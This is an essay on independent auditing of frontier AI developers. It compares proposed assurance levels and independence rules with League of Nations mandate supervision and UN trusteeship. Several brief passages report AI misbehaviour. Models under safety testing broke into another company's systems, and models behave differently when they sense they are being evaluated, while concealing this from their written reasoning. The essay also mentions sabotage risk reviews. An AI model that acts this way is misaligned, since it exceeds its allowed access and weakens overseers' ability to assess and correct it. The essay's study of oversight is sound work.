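# Independent external auditing of AI developers: trustees, mandates, commissions and petitions

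## What an outside audit of an AI developer involves

An external audit of an AI developer is a structured examination of the company's claims, systems and practices by people outside it, ending in a reasoned conclusion that others can rely on. The debate about such audits centers on frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Outside examiners are routine in finance, aviation and medicine, though they often arrived late. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that drugs required approval before sale only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Governments present the same problem of how to supervise a powerful body from outside without running it. The League of Nations faced it with colonial governments, and the United Nations with Iraq's weapons programs.

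### What outsiders cannot see

The public can see a chat window or an API (the interface other software uses to query a model), and the "system card", a report the developer publishes about a new release. Much of the risk may lie in things the public cannot see.

An AI developer has many models at once, including snapshots from different points in training, research models that never leave the company, previews for business partners, versions tuned for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the flagship model is well controlled and still miss a riskier version, a problem Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. Even one fixed model behaves differently with different filters, instructions and tools around it. The company can change those overnight, so a true finding may be false within days.

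Training runs are even harder to see. Only the company knows how it divided its computing hardware among projects, and a large run that doesn't lead to a product may leave no public trace. Internal use of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own with access to tools, may also leave none. Models can be dangerous before they are released. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

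An outside audit also covers security and incident records. Thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues think many similar cases probably never became public. A company can guard its public product tightly but leave its model weights, the numbers from training that make up the finished model, comparatively exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards of the public version. An outsider could judge whether a company has this weakness from its incident reports, minutes and release decisions, but outsiders do not get these records.

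*Frontier AI Auditing* calls it an "abstraction error" when an examiner assesses one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole.

### Evaluation, audit, inspection, certification, trusteeship

People use several words for outside oversight interchangeably. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot break into a well-defended computer network.

An evaluation tests what a particular model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might have the model attack practice networks and count the break-ins. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for measurements of companies as well as models. An audit covers the test and much of its context, including whether the tested model was the one customers got, whether the company ran the tests it describes and reported the ones that went badly, and whether anyone overruled the result.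 Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* similarly distinguishes evaluations of a system's behavior from audits of training design, deployment and security.

Inspectors visit the company's premises, sometimes at short notice, and examine the machines and records themselves rather than rely on what the company chooses to send. Certification is a statement that a product or an organization meets a set standard, so it requires that a good standard already exist.

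A trustee holds power and uses it for the benefit of others, whereas an auditor can only inspect and report. A trustee on an AI company's board could vote against a release, but an auditor could only report that it was unsafe, and the company could still go ahead with it.

### Six questions for any supervising body

Whatever name a supervising body goes by, the answers to six questions settle most of what it can achieve:

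1. Who appoints it, and who can dismiss it?
2. Who pays it?
3. Who sets the scope of its work?
4. What may it see, test and ask?
5. Who decides what it publishes?
6. Who must act on a finding, and what happens if they do not?

An auditor's independence depends on who appoints it, who pays it, who sets its scope and who controls publication. Access is what the auditor may see, and enforcement is whether anyone must act on its findings. Publication needs separate attention because an auditor that is well chosen and well paid can still be overruled on which passages are redacted from its report. Scope is probably the easiest to overlook, since a company can give an auditor full access within a narrow scope and still reveal little.

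Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that access must also include people to talk to. In an interview with Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), he says that auditors given a million documents get nothing done, just like auditors given no access.

### Why one good answer is not enough

A body with superb access and no enforcement cannot make up the one with the other. For an outside body to bring about a correction, somebody has to find the fault, report it to a person who can act, and get that person to act. The chances multiply:

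chance of correction = chance of discovery × chance of a report, given discovery × chance of action, given a report

The formula does not assume that the three are unrelated, since each later chance is conditional on the step before it.

As an example with invented numbers, if auditors find 80% of the serious faults in a company, half of those findings reach someone with the power to act, through a report, and a quarter of the reported faults lead to a fix, then the company corrects one serious fault in ten (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10). The auditors' 80% detection rate would still look impressive.

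If only one link improves, the result cannot exceed the product of the other two chances. Perfect discovery raises it from 10% to 12.5%, which is hardly worth the effort, while perfect reporting raises it to 20% and certain action to 40%. A regime with 90% discovery, 75% reporting and 60% action would also reach about 40%, and that seems much more attainable than getting a company to fix everything anyone reports.

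Access mainly affects whether auditors discover faults, and enforcement mainly affects whether reported faults lead to action. Independence affects both how hard auditors look and whether they report what they find. The arithmetic leaves out faults that a company fixes as soon as an auditor mentions them, and faults that the prospect of an audit may prevent. The steps may also affect one another, since a company that expects a fine for every reported fault has a reason to show its auditors less.

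### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

Brundage and colleagues published what is probably the fullest design for such a regime in January 2026. The paper has more than 40 authors, and a fair number work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, so it partly describes what people in a young profession want it to become. They want auditors to verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information for both. Verification alone would be of little use, because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" would pass.

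The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as cyberattacks or work on biological weapons.
- **Unintended system behavior**, from the deletion of critical files to a system that resists human control.
- **Information security**, meaning theft of or tampering with models, research and user data.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or help with self-harm.

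The group tested the list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every case that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. The list leaves out slow structural change, such as the loss of skills across a society, because the group wanted risks that can be traced to something a particular company did or failed to do.

Eight design principles follow: broad coverage of risks, a view of the whole organization, stated levels of assurance, deep and secure access, continuous monitoring, independent experts, rigorous method and clear reporting. The detail under them is more useful than the principles themselves, some of which are close to platitudes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. A finding should name the conditions it depends on, such as the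 model version and the safety settings, and should lapse when those change. Auditors should choose their own methods instead of checking the company's. If the company objects to a draft, the record should include the objection and the answer to it.

The proposal centers on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Duration | Evidence the auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
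|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system ("black-box" access), including its written reasoning and with safety filters off; an organization chart; written statements from the company | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems ("gray-box"); samples of training logs; records of computing use, release decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | Trouble in unsampled areas, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
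| AAL-3, high | Several years | A full view of all models ("white-box") and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself, several separate audit teams, short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that no designer of the checks has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

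The levels differ in how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they accept the company's statements largely at face value and can report at most something like "in three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks." At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, but a reader who thinks the company would cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for such readers, and the group had in mind agreements between the United States and China, where each side would assume the worst of the other.

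For now, they recommend at least AAL-1 for every frontier developer, and AAL-2 soon for the few with the most advanced models. In their view, AAL-1 audits had barely begun. One of the first was METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, with each date conditional on investment. They say their cost figures carry "very high uncertainty", and the dates are also very uncertain.

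The independence rules draw heavily on those in finance. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose any they hold. Audit firms should keep auditing separate from consulting and should not depend on one client for a large part of their income. Other fields set the limit at 10% or 15% of fees, which may be unworkable with so few frontier developers. People who move between auditor and developer should observe a cooling-off period. Auditors' pay should never depend on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues admit that this last rule does not go far enough, since an auditor may still want next year's contract. From AAL-3 upward, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy as possible sources, but do not choose among them.

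The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. The public would get a summary, and the auditor would vouch for its fairness. An arbitrator or a standards body would settle disputes over redaction.

The proposal does more for discovery and honest reporting than for action. The four levels mostly raise the chance that an audit discovers a problem, and the independence rules raise the chance that the auditor reports it honestly. The proposal says that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply, and notes that existing law contains few substantive standards. It recommends insurance and government purchasing rules as remedies, and discusses a general legal mandate without endorsing one.

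### Earlier proposals: public auditors and a standards board

The dispute over who should employ the auditors is older. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, adapt slowly, and would hold too much power if they did all the auditing. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues had argued for a larger state role in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). They compared nine existing regimes, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and financial auditing. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, information was sensitive, and claims were expensive to verify. They concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to the model's internals, and leave governance audits, security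 audits and black-box tests to a supervised private market.

That could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the whole field of outside safety assessment probably had only a few hundred full-time staff at the end of 2025. The case for the expense is that auditors selected by a company have a motive to be lenient, while public bodies answer to the public and can hold security clearances. The evidence is weaker than the recommendation, because Stein and colleagues describe who audits what in nine industries but say they did not measure which regimes work.

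Farley and Lansang (2025) proposed a middle course in which the law would require audits, professional auditors would conduct them to established standards, and government would oversee the auditors. The camps are closer than they first appear, since all of them want public oversight and Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-4 would probably need government involvement. They still disagree about who should handle the most sensitive material before audits reach that level.

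Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) warned in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that any fixed standard for AI audits becomes outdated. Their best example is AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used multiple instances of a language model to pursue plans with many steps. Until then, people had assumed that a model that only produced text could not do this, and no internal audit had tested for it. Fixed limits also turn into targets, and public test questions leak into training data. So they proposed a standing AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising the methods, with regulators, the public and the industry taking part. The 2026 proposal includes a similar body, an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies, with the added power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

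The two proposals conflict on how to treat problems that the company fixes. Brundage and colleagues expect the auditor and the company to work together, so that the company can fix problems before the results are published. Manheim and colleagues would have auditors report a failure even if the company repaired it before release. They point out that in accounting, a firm that lied to its auditors does not regain their trust by correcting the lie. An unreported repair removes the fault, but the public cannot tell how often the company needed someone else to find its faults. For a reader deciding how far to trust the company, that is more useful to know than whether the fault was fixed. Manheim and colleagues also want auditors' confidentiality agreements to be public, so that readers know what the auditors may not tell them.

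### Where things stood in autumn 2026

Most access still depended on the developers' consent, including access for embedded evaluators, the newest form, in which outside assessors work inside a company for a period. The laws that might change this were recent or unfinished. New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, does not take effect until January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, which would license independent verification organizations to check developers' safety frameworks, was still a proposal in Congress when Fortune (2026) described it in August. Axios found that evaluators were under pressure from both the pace of new releases and the cost of computing power, and Krywko reported in September that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit. The models were also becoming harder to evaluate. In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models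 answer more cautiously when the user appears to be an AI company's employee. The effect was small on average, but older models had sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognized the person, and newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this.

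## The League of Nations mandates and their supervision by report and petition

In 1919 the victors of the First World War held Germany's colonies and large parts of the Ottoman Empire. The European powers and South Africa wanted to keep what their armies had taken, while Woodrow Wilson, the American president, wanted the territories to move toward self-rule. As a compromise, the victors would govern the territories on behalf of the new League of Nations, under its supervision. No international organization had held such a role before, as Forji Amin notes in *From Colonizers to Guardians* (2026). In the General Act of the Berlin Conference of 1885, the colonial powers had promised to protect the welfare of Africans, but that treaty left enforcement to the colonizers themselves.

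### Article 22 and the three classes of mandate

Article 22 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, covered former enemy territories whose people the drafters considered "not yet able to stand by themselves". Under the article, their well-being and development formed "a sacred trust of civilization". The state governing such a territory, called the mandatory power, was therefore a trustee, at least on paper, and had to account to an outside body for how it governed.

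The drafters did not settle who held sovereignty over the territories, and nobody at Versailles had a clear idea how the system would work in practice, according to *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face*, The Nation's review of the historian Susan Pedersen's book *The Guardians* (2015). The drafters did rank the territories into three classes.

| Class | Main territories | Governing powers | What the League expected |
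|---|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq, Palestine and Transjordan, Syria and Lebanon | Britain, France | Independence, fairly soon |
| B | Tanganyika, Ruanda-Urundi, Cameroon, Togoland | Britain, France, Belgium | Protection and welfare of the inhabitants, with no talk of statehood |
| C | South West Africa, Western Samoa, New Guinea, Nauru, other Pacific islands | South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Japan | Rule practically as part of the governing power's own territory |

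The ranking followed European ideas about how civilized each population was. In class C, little besides outside supervision separated a mandate from annexation.

### The Permanent Mandates Commission

The Permanent Mandates Commission supervised the mandates by examining the governing powers' annual reports and advising the League Council. It could not give orders, impose fines or take a territory away. Only the Council could act on its advice. The Council's first permanent members were Britain, France, Italy and Japan (Maiolo and Robson, *The League of Nations*, 2025), and three of the four held mandates.

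The Commission had nine members at first and usually ten later. They did not represent their governments, according to a report on the League in the National Library of New Zealand, and a majority came from states without mandates. They had no fixed term, and William Rappard of Switzerland and Pierre Orts of Belgium served for all of the Commission's roughly 18 years. A member who annoyed the French or British government therefore did not have to worry about renewal, unlike an AI auditor who hopes for another contract from the developer next year.

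Members of the Permanent Mandates Commission were less independent in outlook than in formal status. Five of the first nine were retired colonial governors, ministers or high officials, and members rarely acted against their home states. All were European except one from Japan, and nobody from a mandated territory ever served on the commission.

At their first session, in October 1921, the members of the Permanent Mandates Commission decided that they could examine every aspect of a territory's administration, not just the points in the Covenant. They asked for copies of all relevant laws and drew up a long questionnaire for every governing power. The questionnaire made it harder for a government to leave an awkward subject out of its report, because readers would notice an unanswered question. The members also accepted information from any source that seemed useful, which often outraged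 the government concerned.

### One year of supervision

The yearly cycle began with the governing power's report on its own administration. Britain's report on Palestine and Transjordan for 1938 ran to more than 230 pages and covered land sales, immigration, shipping and an armed revolt, among other subjects.

The government then sent officials, called "accredited representatives", to Geneva to answer questions. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Thirty-Sixth Session* (1939) record the Commission's questioning of three British officials on June 13, 1939. Rappard asked who had sold the 27,280 dunams of land (about 6,700 acres) that Jewish buyers had acquired from non-Jews that year. S. Moody, of the Palestine government, replied that most of it had belonged to absentee Lebanese and Syrian landlords. Count de Penha Garcia of Portugal said that two paragraphs of the report, on relations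 among the Zionist parties, seemed inconsistent. Van Asbeck, the Dutch member, asked whether Arabs had actively helped new Jewish settlers in Galilee, as speakers in the House of Commons had claimed. Moody had asked the local commissioner, who had found neither hostility nor a warm welcome.

Rappard's question about the revolt was probably the most productive. He praised the report's chronology but said he was more interested in what it left out, such as how the rebels organized themselves. A. S. Kirkbride, the British Resident in Transjordan, described a system of area commanders with gangs of 12 to 25 men under them, and a committee in Damascus that gave the leaders their authority. It also took this question to bring out a significant change in who was fighting. Kirkbride said that 99% of the rebels in 1938 were Palestinian villagers, whereas most of the armed men of 1937 had come from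 neighboring countries.

But every answer came from an employee of the government under examination. When Valentine Dannevig of Norway asked about the ban on the entry of some 10,000 German Jewish children, she could not call a witness with a different account. Moody told her that the problem had come up just before the London talks on Palestine and the government had not wanted to prejudice them.

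After the questioning, the Commission wrote its observations, and the government could reply to them. The League circulated the observations with the minutes, and the Council decided what, if anything, to recommend to the governing power. In one session in 1938, the Commission held 24 meetings and considered reports on six administrations, and its report and minutes went to the Council and the member states on August 20 (League of Nations, 1938). Most of the reports it considered covered 1937, so an abuse in January of that year could take some nineteen months to reach the member states by this route, although representatives updated the Commission when they appeared.

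### How a petition reached Geneva

Inhabitants of the mandated territories had to present their views by petition. The Covenant did not mention petitions, but the Council created a right to petition on January 31, 1923, to make its supervision more effective, according to the International Court of Justice's *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956). Rappard, who then ran the mandates section of the League's secretariat, had pushed for this right along with humanitarian campaigners, over the objections of French and other administrators.

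A serious flaw in the procedure was that inhabitants had to send complaints about the government to that same government, which added its comments and forwarded both to Geneva. The Commission considered the petition and comments together and reported to the Council. The Nation notes that complaints often did not arrive. Those that did could not challenge the mandate itself or the assumption that the inhabitants were unfit to rule themselves. There must also have been people, missing from any statistics, who never wrote because an official they feared would be the first to read their complaint.

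By Pedersen's count, about 10% of petitions succeeded, and 84% came from the Middle Eastern mandates, leaving 16% from those in Africa and the Pacific. People there are unlikely to have had so much less to complain about, since the Commission constantly dealt with forced labor in Cameroon, Ruanda-Urundi and Tanganyika. The Middle East had organized political movements that knew how to lobby, above all the Zionist Organization under Chaim Weizmann. The number of petitions from a territory probably depended more on its inhabitants' capacity to complain than on how badly their government treated them.

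The Commission's members knew that written petitions were often not enough, and thought that hearing petitioners in person would sometimes be "useful, if not indispensable" for judging whether a complaint was well founded. In 1926 they put the question to the Council without a definite recommendation. The Council consulted the governing powers, all of which objected, and on March 7, 1927, it resolved to leave the procedure as it was. It did allow for an "exceptional procedure" where the usual means could not produce the necessary information, but the Commission never heard a petitioner in person. The Court later held that the Council had been legally free to permit hearings. The governing powers also resisted the Commission's attempt in 1926 to widen its questionnaire.

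Members could still meet petitioners privately. According to the *Statement of the United States of America*, submitted to the International Court of Justice in the same case, members could not officially use what they heard unless the petitioner also put it in writing.

The governing powers also rejected on-the-spot surveys. The Commission's Italian chairman, the Marquis Theodoli, did once travel to Ovamboland in South West Africa, where the South African administrator offered him cigars, European cheeses and a chance to "shoot something". It was some way from an inspection. (Both visits and oral hearings came in under the United Nations.)

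### Bombs in South West Africa and Syria

The Commission faced its first serious test in 1922, over South West Africa. South Africa had given the Bondelswarts' land to white settlers and used the Bondelswarts as forced labor on it. When they protested, South Africa bombed their villages. The killings drew criticism abroad, and the Commission had to work out what a mandate forbade.

Some of the Commission's members considered force against native dissent an unavoidable part of the work of civilization, while others, such as Frederick Lugard, a former British colonial governor, insisted that peaceful progress was possible. The Commission eventually criticized South Africa, and Pedersen considers this a real achievement because it distinguished a mandate under international supervision from ordinary colonial rule. The criticism had little effect in the territory. South Africa continued to spend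 very little on education there, and 90% of that went to the white inhabitants.

In 1925 a revolt began among the Druze of Syria, and French forces bombarded Damascus while putting it down. The Commission took care not to appear too much at odds with France and largely accepted its explanations. France was among the least cooperative of the governing powers. Its colonial officials apparently tried to persuade Harvard to suppress a book by the scholar Raymond Buell, who had criticized French conduct in Africa.

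France and South Africa both bombed people whose welfare they held in trust, and South Africa, the weaker of the two, received the clearer criticism. Two cases don't establish a rule, and the Commission may have found the facts in Syria harder to judge. But France, unlike South Africa, had a permanent seat on the Council. The Commission also didn't have to uncover either attack, since an aerial attack or the shelling of a city is difficult to keep secret.

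### The Samoan petitions

Nearly every man in Western Samoa supported the territory's complaint. About 8,000 Samoans petitioned for freedom from New Zealand's rule, when the territory had an estimated 8,500 adult men.

The League received the Samoan petition from the New Zealand government in late May 1928, as the New Zealand Herald (1928) reported, less than three weeks before the Mandates Commission's session opened on June 12. A New Zealand Royal Commission had already spent six weeks investigating in Samoa, and the government forwarded that commission's report to Geneva. Much of the evidence therefore came from an investigation that the accused government had set up.

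New Zealand sent Sir James Parr and Sir George Richardson, the administrator whose conduct the petitions complained about, to answer questions. O. F. Nelson, who had petitioned against Richardson, also traveled to Geneva, but had "no standing" to speak before the Commission, according to the Press Association's *Samoan Mandate*. Lugard, whom Pedersen singles out as sincere about putting indigenous interests first where feasible, tried and failed to get his colleagues to agree that none of them would see Nelson even in private.

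The Commission dismissed the petition, and accounts differ on how much attention it paid first. Its report to the Council, reproduced in NZETC's online copy of *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods* by Newton Rowe, another of the petitioners, says that the members carefully considered the petitions and spent several sittings on the documents. The Nation's reviewer writes that they gave no consideration to the petition or to the call for self-rule. Both accounts could be largely true, because the members could have spent days on the conduct of officials without considering who should govern Samoa, a question the rules excluded. An auditor of an AI company would be in much the same position if its terms excluded the decision to build a system at all, however thoroughly it examined everything else.

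### The split over Palestine in 1939

In May 1939 Britain published a White Paper, a statement of government policy, on Palestine. It limited Jewish immigration for five years, after which further immigration would require Arab consent. It also restricted land sales to Jews and envisaged an independent state. The Commission had to judge whether this policy was compatible with the mandate, which obliged Britain to support a Jewish National Home.

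The colonial secretary, Malcolm MacDonald, came to Geneva himself to defend the policy. Van Asbeck argued that immigration had until then depended on how many people the economy could absorb. Making it depend on the consent of its strongest opponents, he said, was a new interpretation of the mandate, not just the change of emphasis that Britain claimed. MacDonald replied that economic capacity had always been an upper limit on immigration, not a target. He also reminded the members that in 1930 they had declared Britain's obligations to Jews and Arabs to be of equal weight. The point was fair, and van Asbeck could only answer that he had disagreed with that view since 1937.

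MacDonald also relied on a message of January 1918, in which a British officer, Commander Hogarth, told King Hussein of the Hejaz that Jewish settlement would have to be compatible with the political and economic freedom of the existing population. The chairman had not heard of this message until quite recently. Van Asbeck pointed out that Britain had not mentioned it at the Commission's extraordinary session on Palestine in 1937, when there was every occasion to do so. The government regarded the message as important evidence of its obligations, but after well over a decade of annual reports and questioning, the Commission learned of it only when the government needed it for its own case. An auditor who sees only what a company decides to send could miss important evidence in the same way.

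All seven members present found that the policy conflicted with the interpretation the Commission had always given the mandate, with the agreement of Britain and the Council (The Spectator, 1939). They then considered whether the policy might be compatible with a different interpretation. The members from Belgium, Switzerland, Norway and the Netherlands could not say that the policy conformed to the mandate, while those from Britain, France and Portugal thought that circumstances justified it, provided the Council did not object (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *League Body Majority Holds White Paper Violates Mandate Partition Urged as Solution*).

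The American consul in Geneva reported in *The Consul at Geneva (Everett) to the Secretary of State* (1939) that Penha Garcia had tried and failed to find a compromise, and that the members did not want to submit a majority and a minority opinion, preferring to refer the Council to the minutes and let it draw its own conclusions. The text they published did refer the Council to the minutes, but it also gave the count of four to three.

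The members sat as individuals rather than for their governments, but their nationality clearly mattered, though it did not decide every vote. The British member defended Britain throughout, and the French member supported him. The Belgian member voted with the critics, even though Belgium also held a mandate.

The Council was due to open its session on September 8, but Germany invaded Poland a week earlier, and the Council never ruled on the finding. Britain maintained that its policy was faithful to the mandate and continued it. In February 1940 it issued regulations that closed about 63% of Palestine to Jewish land purchases and restricted them in another 32%. Those figures are estimates by the Jewish Agency, a party to the dispute, in COJS's *Documents and Correspondence Relating to Palestine*. The Spectator (1940) considered the White Paper about as good a compromise as anyone could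 have reached, but thought it serious that a majority of the Commission, including its ablest members, had found against it.

The Commission identified the conflict, questioned the responsible minister and published its finding within about three months of the White Paper, but the policy did not change. The war, which kept the Council from meeting as planned, only partly explains this, since Britain was a member of the Council and would have taken part in the meeting.

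### Did publicity restrain the empires or make them respectable?

In Pedersen's account, the Commission worked through publicity and argument, and she does not claim that it controlled anyone. Every year, governments had to defend their rule to outsiders, on the record and in terms of the inhabitants' welfare. Local movements learned how to lobby an international body by petitioning. She writes that the result was an "uncontainable wave of scrutiny" and that the League helped to bring down the European empires "against its own desires and intentions".

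The best evidence that supervision restrained the governing powers concerns annexation. The Commission held firmly that these powers did not own the territories and could not change their status on their own. When Belgium tried in 1925 to join the administration of Ruanda-Urundi to that of the Congo, the Commission got the Council to criticize the plan. The Commission rarely had such backing for its advice.

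Other historians think the system mostly helped the empires. Maiolo and Robson argue that the League existed to secure the victors' control over resources and people, and that its experts turned political objections into technical matters, which made the objectors look merely ignorant. The treatment of the Samoans fits this description well. Forji Amin argues that the language of trusteeship made continued foreign rule look lawful, much as the Berlin Conference had presented the conquest of Africa as an orderly process under international law. Mark Mazower grants that international oversight may have paved the way for decolonization "in a small way", but asks how long colonial rule would have lasted without American opposition and the Second World War. Molly McCullers, who works on Namibia (the former South West Africa), argues that the purpose of a mandate was so vague that independence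 could be delayed indefinitely.

Much of the disagreement depends on what would have happened without the mandates, which is difficult to test. One rough check is whether mandated territories became independent sooner than ordinary colonies. Iraq did, in 1932, though Britain kept control of its defense and oil. South West Africa became independent only in 1990, long after most of Africa, and after a war and decades of litigation. These cases give little support to the idea that supervision sped up independence in the mandated territories. They don't refute Pedersen either, since her claim is about the standing of empire as a whole.

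The two views can also both hold, since the same published minutes could embarrass a government one year and let it boast the next that the League had examined its record. The four episodes mostly support the critics on what happened to the people concerned at the time. AI audits carry a similar risk, because a company can gain a reputation for openness by submitting to regular examination by a body that has no power to make it change anything.

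### What carries over to AI companies

An AI version of the cycle would start with a yearly risk report in which each frontier developer answers a questionnaire written by its supervisor. The questions might cover which models the company uses internally, which training runs never led to a product, and who overruled a safety team. The supervisor would send every company the same questions each year, so readers could compare the answers and see which questions a company had avoided.

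Executives and the staff who did the work would then have to appear and answer follow-up questions. Moody and Kirkbride gave the Commission facts that it had not found in 230 pages, which supports Maurice Chiodo's point about access to people as well as documents. It would be sensible to publish the transcript, with security redactions decided by someone other than the company. Unlike the Commission, the supervisor should be able to call people who disagree with management.

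Complaints should go straight to the supervisor. Under the League's rules, an engineer who believed her company had hidden a failed safety test would have had to give her complaint to the company and wait for it to add its comments. The company needs a chance to respond, because some complaints will be wrong or malicious, but it can do so after the supervisor has the original. Where revealing who wrote the complaint would expose that person to retaliation, the company can respond without being told. The supervisor should also be free to request relevant records after a private conversation, even if the person makes no written complaint.

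The comparison is weaker on how harms and dangers are discovered. The Bondelswarts knew that South Africa had bombed them. People harmed by an AI system may not know that a model was involved, and outsiders may not know about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. The supervisor would therefore learn less from public petitions than in the 1920s and depend more on staff and on direct access to the company's systems. Annual reports would also be too infrequent for companies that can change their models overnight, so companies would have to report after major releases and incidents as well.

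When Britain granted Iraq independence, the main effect was to end the League's supervision while British influence continued. An AI developer might similarly move its riskiest work to a subsidiary or a country outside the supervisor's reach, so the rules would have to cover that work wherever it is done and whichever legal entity does it.

The largest difference is who receives the findings. Britain and France sat on the Council that heard the Commission's advice about them, and no higher authority could compel them. Governments can fine AI companies or stop a release, so a supervisor with the Commission's methods could achieve far more if it reported to a regulator with those powers. It would lose that advantage if it reported to an industry body on which the developers had seats.

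## The UN Trusteeship Council and the dispute over South West Africa

When the League of Nations dissolved itself in April 1946, the Charter of its successor, the United Nations, already provided for a new system of supervision. The UN Trusteeship Council could send people to inspect a territory and could hear its inhabitants in person, which the governing powers had not allowed the Permanent Mandates Commission to do. But a territory came under the Council only if its governing power agreed, and South Africa never agreed for South West Africa. The dispute came before the International Court of Justice five times between 1950 and 1971, and the territory became independent, as Namibia, only in 1990.

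### What the Charter changed

Chapter XIII of the UN Charter divided the seats on the Trusteeship Council equally between states that governed trust territories, known as administering authorities, and states that did not. The permanent members of the Security Council always had a seat. Each member's representative spoke for a government, whereas the League's commissioners had sat as individuals. This probably made the system somewhat less independent, but it brought in members such as India and the Soviet Union, which were willing to criticize the colonial powers.

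In the League Council, decisions normally had to be unanimous and a governing power voted on its own mandate, so in principle it could block any criticism. The Trusteeship Council decided by simple majority, so a single government could no longer prevent a recommendation, although the Council could still only recommend.

Article 87 of the Charter allowed the Council to consider annual reports, accept petitions and arrange periodic visits. Article 88 turned the League commission's questionnaire into a treaty obligation. Visits had to take place "at times agreed upon with the administering authority", so a mission could not arrive unannounced.

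Petitioners no longer had to submit their complaint through the government they were complaining about. The United Nations' *Article 87*, a record of the Council's practice, explains that the Secretary-General had to circulate almost every petition promptly, including anonymous ones. The government could still comment, but by then the other members could have read the original petition. The Council could also hear petitioners in person. It normally refused complaints that a competent local court could deal with.

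*Chapter XII* of the United Nations Charter made one large exception, for "strategic areas". A trusteeship agreement could designate all or part of a territory as a strategic area, and the Security Council then supervised it. The United States obtained this status for the Pacific islands it had captured from Japan. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it could veto any decision about them.

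### The eleven territories

Ten of the eleven trust territories had been League mandates. The other, Somaliland, was a former Italian colony that Italy now governed as trustee.

| Territory | Governing state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tanganyika | Britain | Independent, 1961 |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | Independent as Rwanda and Burundi, 1962 |
| Somaliland | Italy | Independent as part of Somalia, 1960 |
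| British Togoland | Britain | Joined Ghana, 1957 |
| French Togoland | France | Independent as Togo, 1960 |
| British Cameroons | Britain | Divided between Nigeria and Cameroon, 1961 |
| French Cameroons | France | Independent as Cameroon, 1960 |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | Independent, 1962 |
| Nauru | Australia, with Britain and New Zealand | Independent, 1968 |
| New Guinea | Australia | Independent as part of Papua New Guinea, 1975 |
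| Pacific Islands (strategic) | United States | Three states in free association with the United States, and one US commonwealth; Palau was the last to leave, in 1994 |

With no territories left, the Council suspended its operations on November 1, 1994. It still formally exists and can meet if needed, according to the United Nations' *International Trusteeship System*.

### A mission to Tanganyika

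The Charter did not say how often visits should happen. The territories lay in three regions, East Africa, West Africa and the Pacific, so the Council sent a mission to one region each year, and each territory could expect a visit about every three years.

The mission that reached Tanganyika in August 1954 had members from New Zealand, the United States, India and El Salvador. They met British officials and the Tanganyika African National Union, a party that Julius Nyerere and others had founded weeks earlier. Most members concluded that the territory could govern itself within 20 to 25 years, and perhaps sooner. Britain rejected any timetable. In March 1955 Nyerere presented his party's case to the Trusteeship Council in person in New York, whereas O. F. Nelson of Samoa had not been able to present his own case in person in Geneva.

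Tanganyika became independent on December 9, 1961, at least 13 years ahead of the mission's estimate. The mission probably deserves little of the credit, since Uganda and Kenya, neighboring British territories that the Council did not supervise, became independent soon after, in 1962 and 1963. But the visit gave a very young party an audience abroad and a published estimate to quote against the government.

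### The Marshallese petition against nuclear tests

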